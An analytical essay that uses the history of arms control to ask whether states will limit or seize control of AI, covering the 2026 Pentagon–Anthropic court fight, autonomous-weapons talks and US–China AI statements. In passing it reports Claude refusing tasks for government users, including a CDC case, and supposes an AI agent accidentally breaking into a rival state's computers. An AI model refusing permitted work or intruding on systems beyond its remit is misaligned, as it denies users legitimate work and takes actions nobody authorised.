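START, signed in 1991, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 long-range warheads each under its counting rules. New START lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads starting in 2018. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits for the first time in decades.

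Even after these large cuts, to 1,550 warheads each, either side could still destroy the other's major cities several times over. That surplus also made cheating less dangerous. If one side had secretly kept 50 extra warheads under New START, it would have had about 3 percent more than its rival. If both had agreed to go to zero, the same 50 would have given the cheater a monopoly. Rivals can therefore make large cuts with fairly good monitoring, but they would need almost perfect monitoring to eliminate the weapons.

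### Landmines come back

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines. Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Finland hesitated because of its long border with Russia, then joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines within four years.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, five states that border Russia left the convention banning anti-personnel mines: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All gave the required six months' notice. Ukraine, where Russia uses mines heavily, told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the convention has no provision for this.

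The five withdrawals are good evidence for both schools. As realists would expect, the states gave up mines when Russia seemed less dangerous and wanted them back when it became more dangerous. But they left openly and followed the exit rules, and nobody has shown that they hid stocks beforehand. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty, so the Russian threat alone doesn't explain which states left.

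### Does the pattern hold?

| What states gave up | Its value to them at the time | Could they get it back? |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa's bombs | Low once the Cubans had left Angola | Yes, since it kept the uranium and the expertise |
| Soviet warheads in Ukraine | Disputed, because Moscow had the codes | Only by building a warhead industry |
| Libya's nuclear programme | Low for years to come | Only by buying it again |
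| American biological weapons | Low beside nuclear weapons | Yes, probably within a few years |
| Intermediate-range missiles | Considerable, though other missiles could hit the same targets | Yes, and Russia did |
| Landmines in Finland | Moderate in 2012, much higher after 2022 | Yes, quickly |

States have mostly given up weapons that had little military value, weapons they could not operate, or weapons they had more of than they needed. None of the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) has given up its arsenal.

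A government that has given up a weapon has good reason to call it useless, so relying on its explanation risks circular reasoning. De Klerk called South Africa's nuclear deterrent superfluous three years after ordering its destruction. However, there is independent evidence that the country's position had changed. Cuba signed an agreement to withdraw its troops from Angola in December 1988, before he took office.

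The INF Treaty fits the pattern least well. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, including some of its best. Before 1987, few realists would have predicted such a lopsided bargain, though a realist can answer that the Soviet Union kept thousands of other warheads and was in economic trouble.

Britain and France cut their nuclear arsenals after the Soviet collapse but did not give them up, which suggests that a weaker threat is not enough by itself to make states disarm. Both were in less danger than at any time since 1945, but they could not be sure it would last, and this is the reason realists give for keeping a weapon. Prestige may also have played a part, and we can't tell the two motives apart from their behaviour alone.

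Nine states have nuclear weapons today. If South Africa is the only other state that ever really controlled any, then one of ten nuclear states has given them up. If Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also count, four of thirteen have. None of the five great powers has done so.

Those five have kept their weapons for a combined 360 years or so since their first tests. If each had the same independent chance of disarming every year, and that chance were above 0.8 percent, the probability that at least one would have disarmed by now would be at least 95 percent. This suggests that a given great power has at most about an 8 percent chance of giving up its arsenal within a decade. But the years are not independent, because the five respond to each other and seldom seriously consider disarming, so this history provides much less evidence than 360 separate decisions would.

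### The cases we don't see

The record is also subject to selection effects. As Downs and colleagues argued, states tend to sign treaties they will find easy to keep. Suppose that governments consider giving up 100 weapons, 80 of minor value and 20 that they regard as vital, and that they give up 40 of the minor weapons and one of the vital ones. The overall rate is 41%, but the rate for vital weapons is only 5%, so using the overall rate to predict whether states will give up a vital weapon would overestimate the chance about eightfold.

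Secret violations bias the record in the same direction. A 1978 list of states complying with the Biological Weapons Convention would probably have included the Soviet Union, which was secretly violating it. Since some cheating stays hidden for decades, compliance with recent agreements probably looks better than it is.

But another selection effect makes states look less restrained than they are. Histories of disarmament leave out most of the countries that could have built nuclear weapons and never did. Allison recalls that John F. Kennedy predicted 25 to 30 nuclear states by the 1970s, and there are nine today. Sweden and Switzerland studied the bomb and decided not to build it. It seems much easier to get a state to forgo a weapon than to give one up, although many of the states that held back had American protection or faced American pressure. None of them was a great power competing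 with an equal, so their restraint doesn't refute Kissinger either.

Ukraine, Libya and Iraq were attacked after giving up weapons or weapons programmes, while South Africa and Kazakhstan were not. This comparison can mislead, because the first three already had powerful enemies, which made them more likely both to be pressed to disarm and to be attacked later. Disarmament may have added to their danger, but counting which states were later attacked can't show by how much.

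### How far AI resembles these cases

Frontier AI has few of the features that made it possible for states to give up earlier weapons. Governments are investing in it heavily because they expect its value to rise. It is also a major part of the economy, whereas a stockpile of nerve gas has no civilian use. Zaidi and Dafoe add that each additional nuclear weapon has less strategic value once a state can reliably retaliate after an attack, but they see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. If there is no such point, neither side has a surplus to trade away, and even a little cheating might matter.

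Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons is the most encouraging precedent. A leading state may willingly give up a capability that helps weaker enemies more than it helps the state itself. Models that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus could be one such capability, and the United States and China would lose little military power by keeping them out of circulation. The precedent supports limits on particular abilities, but it offers much less support for limits on the models that governments want for cyber operations, intelligence or weapons research.

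South Africa's example is harder to follow with AI. Inspectors could compare the uranium that a plant should have produced with the uranium in storage. Nobody can do the same with model weights, because they are too easy to copy. Governments could more plausibly dismantle chips or chip factories, which inspectors could count. Countries that host data centres running models controlled by a foreign company are in a similar position to Ukraine. Such a country could seize the buildings and still be unable to use what was inside.

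The Baruch Plan is the closest parallel to proposals for an international AI body, and it suggests two difficulties for them. Baruch wanted his authority to lead the world in atomic research so that it could recognise misuse. An AI authority might need the world's best models for the same reason, which would make it very powerful and very tempting to capture. The American scientists whose report Baruch adapted wanted to spread the authority's plants across countries, so that no state would gain a decisive lead if the system collapsed. But Baruch also estimated that a state would need 12 months to make a bomb after seizing a plant, which would give other states some time to react. A government that seized a data centre with a working model and its weights might be able to use them the same day.

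Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that AI was more open and international than early nuclear technology. That difference has narrowed, since the leading companies now keep their weights and many of their methods secret and the US government has restricted foreigners' access to some models. They also noted a difference that remains important, which is that states controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, while private companies develop most AI. De Klerk's government owned its six devices and could order them destroyed. To do the same with frontier models, an American president would first need legal authority over the companies that own them.

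## Whether governments take control of AI from the companies that build it

A president who wanted to shut down a frontier model, or use it without limits, would have to deal with the company that owns it. Structural realism does not account for companies, so the argument that governments will take control of AI from them rests on an older idea of what a state is.

In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Others may use force only as far as the state allows. A security guard may carry a gun because the law permits it, but a militia that fights without permission challenges the state.

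Weber's definition of the state allows private companies to make weapons. Lockheed Martin builds fighter jets but doesn't decide whom they bomb. A company would threaten the state's monopoly on force if it used force on its own, or if the state could no longer use force without the company's consent. AI companies have no armies, so the dispute is about whether the state would need their consent to use force.

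### A prediction and a principle

Ben Thompson, who writes a newsletter on the technology business, argued in March 2026 that no state will tolerate an independent power built on AI. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* doesn't mention Weber and gets to this conclusion by way of nuclear weapons:

1. Law between states means little unless someone can enforce it, so what counts is the power to coerce.
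2. A few capabilities limit what even the United States can do. It can bomb Iran, but not North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.
3. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, a company that controls it is building a power base that could rival the US military.
4. The government will therefore make the company leave the final say over its models to Congress and the president, or it will destroy the company or remove its leader.

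Thompson accepts that today's models are not nearly this powerful, so the last step of his argument is a forecast about later models. He also says he doesn't want Anthropic destroyed.

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, defended the government on the grounds that elected leaders rather than corporate executives should regulate the military. Thompson agrees, but keeps this separate from his own argument, which would apply equally to a dictatorship. Evidence about how governments behave can test Thompson's prediction but not Luckey's principle, which could be right even if every government gave in to its suppliers.

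Luckey also argues that if a contract allows autonomous weapons only for defence, someone has to decide whether protecting a ship during an offensive counts as defence, and he wants that person to answer to voters. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company that refuses to sell its product for one purpose isn't commanding the army, and that voters also elect the legislators who limit what a president may do to a supplier.

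Amodei complained partly that the law is out of date. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Thompson shares this worry but wants Congress to deal with it. A law would be a better safeguard than one company's terms of service, which the next chief executive can change, but it gives no protection until Congress passes it.

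Thompson's argument is weakest where it moves from states to companies. No court can force the United States to obey international law, but American courts can order the Pentagon to stop punishing a supplier, and Anthropic soon asked two of them to do so.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms always prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. With those limits in place, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, cleared the company for top-secret work and signed an agreement with it in July 2025 worth up to $200 million.

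That autumn the Department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law did not account for AI. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

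The Department also feared that the company might object during an operation. Semafor, as quoted by Thompson, reported that an Anthropic official and an executive at Palantir, one of the firms through which the military used Claude, had discussed the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela. The executive took the official's comments as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied objecting. Judge Rita Lin of the California court, describing what appears to be the same incident, treated it as undisputed that Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic had not objected.

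Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, gave another reason. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. A commander could reasonably object to having to ask, even if the company always said yes.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to force it to comply. Amodei refused and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

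On the 27th, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth barred any company that did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work the same day.

Hegseth signed formal designations under two statutes on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

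### Why two statutes gave two results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under one of the statutes to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
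| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Winner | Anthropic | The Department, 2–1 |

Lin read the first statute as a defence against covert sabotage by hostile actors. Anthropic had openly insisted on its contract terms, and the government could not explain why this made it a likely saboteur.

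In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit relied on the broader wording of the second statute. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, which affects what it will do for the Department. The majority held that this training counts as manipulation because the word doesn't always imply bad intent, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to an Associated Press report in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, but thought them irrelevant.

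Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the second statute also required malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Her reading is natural because the phrase "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats.

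The wording explains only part of the disagreement. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, citing Hegseth's public attack on the company's "arrogance". Katsas found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Department considered essential. Lin was also reviewing Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's boycott, which look more punitive than a purchasing decision. But she held that the designation under the first statute was retaliation too, and Hegseth made both designations on the same day for the same stated reasons.

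The judges also disagreed about what Anthropic controls. By the time of the rulings, the government had dropped its claim that the company could alter Claude after delivery. Lin therefore saw nothing unusually risky about the product, since the limits on its use were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Katsas considered it enough that Anthropic had shaped the model before delivery, and noted that Claude had refused tasks for government users. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

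Katsas's point applies beyond this lawsuit. A government with its own copy of a model can still depend on choices the company made in training, and it will depend on the company again for the next model.

A spokesperson told MeriTalk in the autumn that the Department had stopped using Anthropic's products. But when Michael was asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all, he gave a narrower answer, "Not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

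On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

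### Submission, destruction or another supplier

Thompson was right that the government would resist a supplier's veto. The Pentagon gave up a model that Hegseth said had "exquisite capabilities" rather than accept two limits on its use. Even Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. The two courts disagreed about how far the government could go in punishing Anthropic, but neither said the government had to accept the company's terms.

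In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute defends the Department on this ground. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI reserving control over lawful military uses. That is a reasonable argument for switching suppliers, but it doesn't justify forbidding every defence contractor to trade with the company.

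Hegseth's boycott came closest to destroying Anthropic, because the company rents computing power from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of them Pentagon contractors. The government's lawyers conceded in court that no statute authorised the boycott. According to Mondaq, the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld still lets contractors use Claude in work unrelated to the Department. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November in the largest stock market listing on record. The company has survived without submitting, though it says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

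The courts might protect a company less when the stakes are higher. In April, during the Iran war, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Department obtains vital AI in wartime. Thompson expects the real clash to come when AI is much more powerful, and judges may then defer to the government even more.

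The government could also turn to other suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Suppose that unrestricted use of Claude is worth 100 to the Pentagon and restricted use 90. Accepting the limits would also encourage other suppliers to demand their own, which would reduce the value by 20. Compelling Anthropic to supply Claude would reduce it by 25 through lawsuits, delays and departing engineers, and switching to a rival's model would reduce it by 8. Switching is then the best choice if the rival's model is nearly as good (worth 95, or 87 after the reduction), but if it is much worse (worth 40, or 32 after the reduction), the best choice is to compel Anthropic, which yields 75 compared with 70 for accepting the limits.

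| | Rival's model is nearly as good | Rival's model is much worse |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the company's limits | 70 | 70 |
| Switch to the rival | 87 | 32 |
| Compel supply | 75 | 75 |

The Pentagon should switch to a rival model if a good one is available, and otherwise compel the company to supply its own. If the Pentagon didn't care about the precedent, accepting the company's limits would be worth 90 and be the best choice in both cases. Destroying the company is never better than switching, because it leaves the Pentagon with the same rival model and the country with one fewer AI company. It makes sense only if the government sees the company itself as a danger, which Thompson expects to happen eventually.

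The government's treatment of Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding flaws in software, fits this pattern. Michael said in May that Mythos had particular capabilities in this area and called it "a separate national security moment". Officials discussed working with Anthropic on it despite the designations. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Department of War, had begun to deploy it. The agency has more reason to tolerate Anthropic if it finds Mythos hard to replace.

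Thompson's essay allows that a government can switch suppliers. He writes that the stand-off was arguably ending as it should, with another supplier replacing Anthropic in the Pentagon's systems. The choice he describes between submission and destruction is therefore better read as a forecast for a company with no close rival, whereas Anthropic had several in 2026.

Competition also means that one company's refusal does little to restrain a government. If five companies could each supply a model, and each had an independent 80 percent chance of refusing a particular use, the chance that all five would refuse would be about 33 percent. Companies could raise those odds by coordinating. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but they did so in a personal capacity, and OpenAI still took the Pentagon's business. Amodei told his staff in a memo that the safeguards OpenAI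 had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon were "safety theater."

### From contracts to nationalisation

A government can take control of AI in several ways, and most of them leave the company in private hands.

| Form of control | What the government gains | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A say over how it uses the models it buys | Ownership, other customers and the design of the next model |
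| Licensing | A say over which models the company may release, and to whom | Ownership and most decisions about development |
| Compelled supply | Use of a model that the company would rather withhold | Ownership and, usually, payment |
| Public–private project | A large say over what the company builds and how it protects it | Its staff and part of the ownership |
| Nationalisation | The model weights, the data centres and the final say | Nothing, although its researchers may leave |

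The Pentagon prefers to secure its use of AI through contracts. Hegseth's clause allows it to use a company's AI for any lawful purpose, and Trump's June memorandum added a ban on company vetoes. But a contract binds only companies that want the Pentagon's business, so Anthropic could refuse the clause and keep selling to everyone else.

Licensing reaches companies that don't sell to the government. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a licensing agency for the most capable models when he testified to the Senate in May 2023. The Commerce Department's licence demand in June led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shows that officials can have a lot of control over a company without owning any of it.

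Hegseth threatened to compel supply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. It is less clear that the act would let the president make a company remove a contract term or retrain a model. The Anthropic litigation didn't settle the question, because Hegseth carried out his other threat instead.

A public–private project would give the government a share in building the technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, expected Washington to draw the leading laboratories and cloud companies into a national project by 2027 or 2028. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that the government fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. In the original Manhattan Project, the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, but the government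 owned the plant and decided what to do with the plutonium.

Few people advocate outright nationalisation, though the technology entrepreneur Charles Jennings argued for it in Politico in 2023. The United States government has taken over other industries before. Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in 1917, and the government returned them to their owners in 1920. Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority. A president who wanted to seize an AI company would have a much stronger legal position if Congress passed a new law authorising it.

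Partial ownership is easier than full ownership. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. In 2021 a Chinese state entity acquired 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary and a seat on its board. A small stake with a board seat can give a government information and influence without making it responsible for running the business.

None of these arrangements restrains the state. A public–private project or nationalisation would put more of the technology under the people who command the army and police, and no supplier could refuse them. But central ownership would also make the technology easier to stop, as it did with South Africa's nuclear bombs. A president who controlled the only frontier AI project could halt it with one decision, so whether nationalisation made people safer would depend heavily on who was president.

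### Leaving control with the companies

So far, the US government has left companies with most of the control over frontier AI. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

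Anthropic signed four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, while the Pentagon was removing its products. The government invited Anthropic's chief executive to the White House, which it probably would not have done if it were trying to destroy the company. This is further evidence that the dispute was about the terms of military supply, and that the rest of the government was willing to treat Anthropic as a legitimate business.

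The accord is also evidence against the simplest version of the monopoly argument, in which a state takes over a technology as soon as it recognises its strategic value. Trump had recognised AI's strategic value in his June memorandum, yet three months later he settled for a voluntary accord. He did so perhaps partly because he thinks tighter control would slow the companies down, and by that reasoning private ownership strengthens the state.

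Trump said at the signing that he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Choosing an intelligence chief suggests that the White House sees the technology partly as a security matter. But the appointment doesn't by itself give the government new legal power over companies. The Force would shift control to the government only if Clayton could demand, rather than just request, access to unreleased models, delays to releases or changes to what a laboratory builds.

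A defender of Thompson can answer that the government tolerates private control because it could end that control. A president whose officials can get a model withdrawn with a letter has less need to own the company. This argument has some merit, but it could explain any amount of delegation, just as "waiting for a better moment" can explain any amount of restraint between states.

A harder test would come if an auditor advised a company not to release a model that the Pentagon badly wanted, and no rival had a comparable one. If the government accepted the company's refusal, that would be strong evidence against Thompson's prediction. If it seized the model or forced the company to supply it, that would show that the accord had left companies in control only while they and the government wanted the same thing.

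## What limits governments have accepted on their own AI

The White House accord consists mainly of promises by AI companies. Governments have also promised to limit their own AI, mostly in weapons. How much such a promise restrains a state depends on whether it is legally binding, whether outsiders can check compliance, and what the state gives up by keeping it.

### A convention that any member can block

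Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, describes an autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A drone whose operator picks each target is not autonomous in this sense. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when and where.

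The convention's specific bans are in protocols, which its 128 members adopt by consensus, so any member can block a new one. If each member independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 28 percent. In practice, most objections come from the few states that invest heavily in the weapons.

Consensus has sometimes produced a ban. In 1995 the members prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army depended on them. The only later protocol, from 2003, deals with clearing unexploded munitions and bans no weapon. States that wanted to prohibit landmines and cluster munitions wrote separate treaties outside the convention.

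Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch accuses some states of "weaponizing" consensus to prevent progress, in the organization's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The consensus rule also has a practical justification, because the main military powers are more likely to follow a limit they have accepted than one passed over their objections, and some might have stayed out of a convention that could outvote them.

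### Two more years of talks

The experts' last mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), so the result could become a treaty, a code of conduct or a declaration. The group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (United Nations, 2026). In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had welcomed the draft for preserving areas of agreement.

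But American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check AI-selected targets before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*.

The convention's review conference, held every five years, opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year. The United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding instrument, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Russia demanded limits on participation by EU representatives and campaign groups, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. It had used a similar tactic in 2023, when its objection to observers forced an entire meeting to be held informally, according to Reaching Critical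 Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*.

The talks ended before dawn on 21 November. The experts got another two years to develop an instrument and are to recommend its legal form in 2028. Some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the way to a binding instrument was "still open", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, Anews reported. The two-year extension falls between the one-year and five-year proposals, but the opponents of binding rules have not yet conceded anything on legal force.

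Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*, citing The Guardian, reports that Britain, France, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Turkey wanted only a political document. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which also relies on The Guardian, says that European and NATO states supported a protocol or were open to one, but lists Britain, France, Germany and Turkey among the opponents. Perhaps those four would eventually accept a protocol but preferred a political document for now.

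Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons has grown, but the states that matter most still oppose one. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) counted 40 countries calling for new law at the previous review conference and blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking it. By 2026 the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. American opposition to binding rules has also continued through a change of president, and in 2021 the Biden administration offered a voluntary code of conduct.

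A count of supporters probably exaggerates how many states would accept a limit. When Russia is certain to block a treaty, other governments can support it without giving anything up. China has said it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", a position that Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls calculated ambiguity. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with heavy use of drones, also expressed support or openness. That could show willingness to accept a limit that would hamper it, or confidence that Russia would block the treaty.

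The limit would put a military at a disadvantage because enemies can jam radio links. A drone that needs an operator's approval may be useless once it loses contact, while one that picks its own target can keep going. Compliance would also be hard to verify, since the two kinds of drone can differ only in a software setting. Both problems would remain even if the convention's members agreed on a binding protocol in 2028.

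Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is enough. That law already requires armies using autonomous weapons to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. Supporters of a treaty reply that commanders can't properly judge an attack if they don't know where or when it will happen. The ICRC therefore wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict, and those that target people directly. A ban on a type of weapon would give commanders a clearer rule than a duty to judge each attack, though it would still need enforcement.

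### Why 163 votes don't bind the military powers

On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained. Some reports, including Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026), attribute the vote to the General Assembly. The ICRC more precisely calls it a resolution of the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, whose texts normally go to the full Assembly for another vote.

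The number of states voting for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons has barely changed in three years. The first resolution won 164 votes in committee in 2023, with the United States in favour and China abstaining, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that the full General Assembly passed another a year later by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States has since switched from supporting these resolutions to opposing them, although it opposed a binding treaty throughout.

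Committee votes and Assembly resolutions of this kind do not create legal obligations. The majority could use the Assembly to start treaty talks that don't require consensus, but a treaty binds only the states that join it. The supporters therefore have to choose between a weak treaty that the military powers might accept and a strict one that those powers would probably not join.

Suppose the states ready to join a strict treaty carry out 20 percent of the world's unlawful attacks with autonomous weapons, and the treaty would prevent 90 percent of those, or 18 percent of all such attacks. A weak text that every state followed might prevent 10 percent, so the strict treaty would prevent more. But if its members carried out only 5 percent of the attacks, the strict treaty would prevent 4.5 percent, and the weak text would be better.

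A strict treaty can also influence states outside it. The United States never joined the landmine convention, but it used almost no anti-personnel mines in the two decades after 1997. It fought mostly weaker enemies in those years and had other weapons, so the convention may be only part of the reason.

### Who decides to launch nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their published accounts of the meeting. It isn't a treaty, and neither country lets the other inspect its launch systems. Neither government gave up much by making it, because few leaders want to let a machine make a decision that could destroy their own country. The US Congress endorsed a similar principle in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025.

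Even so, a year later the United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against a UN resolution on AI that demanded human control over nuclear command, control and communications systems. The General Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The resolution goes further than the Lima statement, because these systems do much more than carry a launch order, and armed forces may want AI to do some of that other work.

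The United States also objected to the UN's role. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that it voted against a companion resolution on military AI, having supported a similar one in 2024, and said the text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control. These votes suggest that the United States would rather state a limit itself than accept a demand from the UN, but they don't show that it wants a machine to launch its missiles.

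### The incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to the AI-incident channel and to faster work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported. The AI-incident channel would be useful if one country's AI agent accidentally broke into the other's computers, since the victim might mistake the accident for an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other.

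A government will report an incident only if staying silent seems riskier than reporting. Suppose reporting would do it 2 units of harm through embarrassment and exposed secrets, while a rival's mistaken retaliation would do it 100. It should report if it thinks silence carries more than a 2 percent chance of such retaliation. It may stay silent about minor incidents, although reporting those would give officials practice before a serious one.

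In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The claim that they agreed there on AI in military decisions rests on what Bessent told CNBC, and other accounts are weaker.

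| Source | What Trump and Xi reportedly said or agreed |
|---|---|
| Bessent, first statement | Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI |
| Bessent, second statement | No "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved |
| Xinhua | Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control |
| US delegates in Geneva | The two leaders discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons |

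Bessent's two statements, both in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describe different limits. The first would apply to a single drone strike, while the second could allow thousands of automated strikes once a president had approved the war. The American statement in Geneva, relayed by Antena 3, is evidence that the leaders discussed the subject, but not that they agreed on a rule. In the same week, the United States resisted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

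Even human approval of every strike might mean little. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war, according to Antena 3. An officer who approved 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have less than 90 seconds for each, which is hardly enough time to check it. A meaningful rule would have to specify what a person must know before approving a target and how much time they must have.

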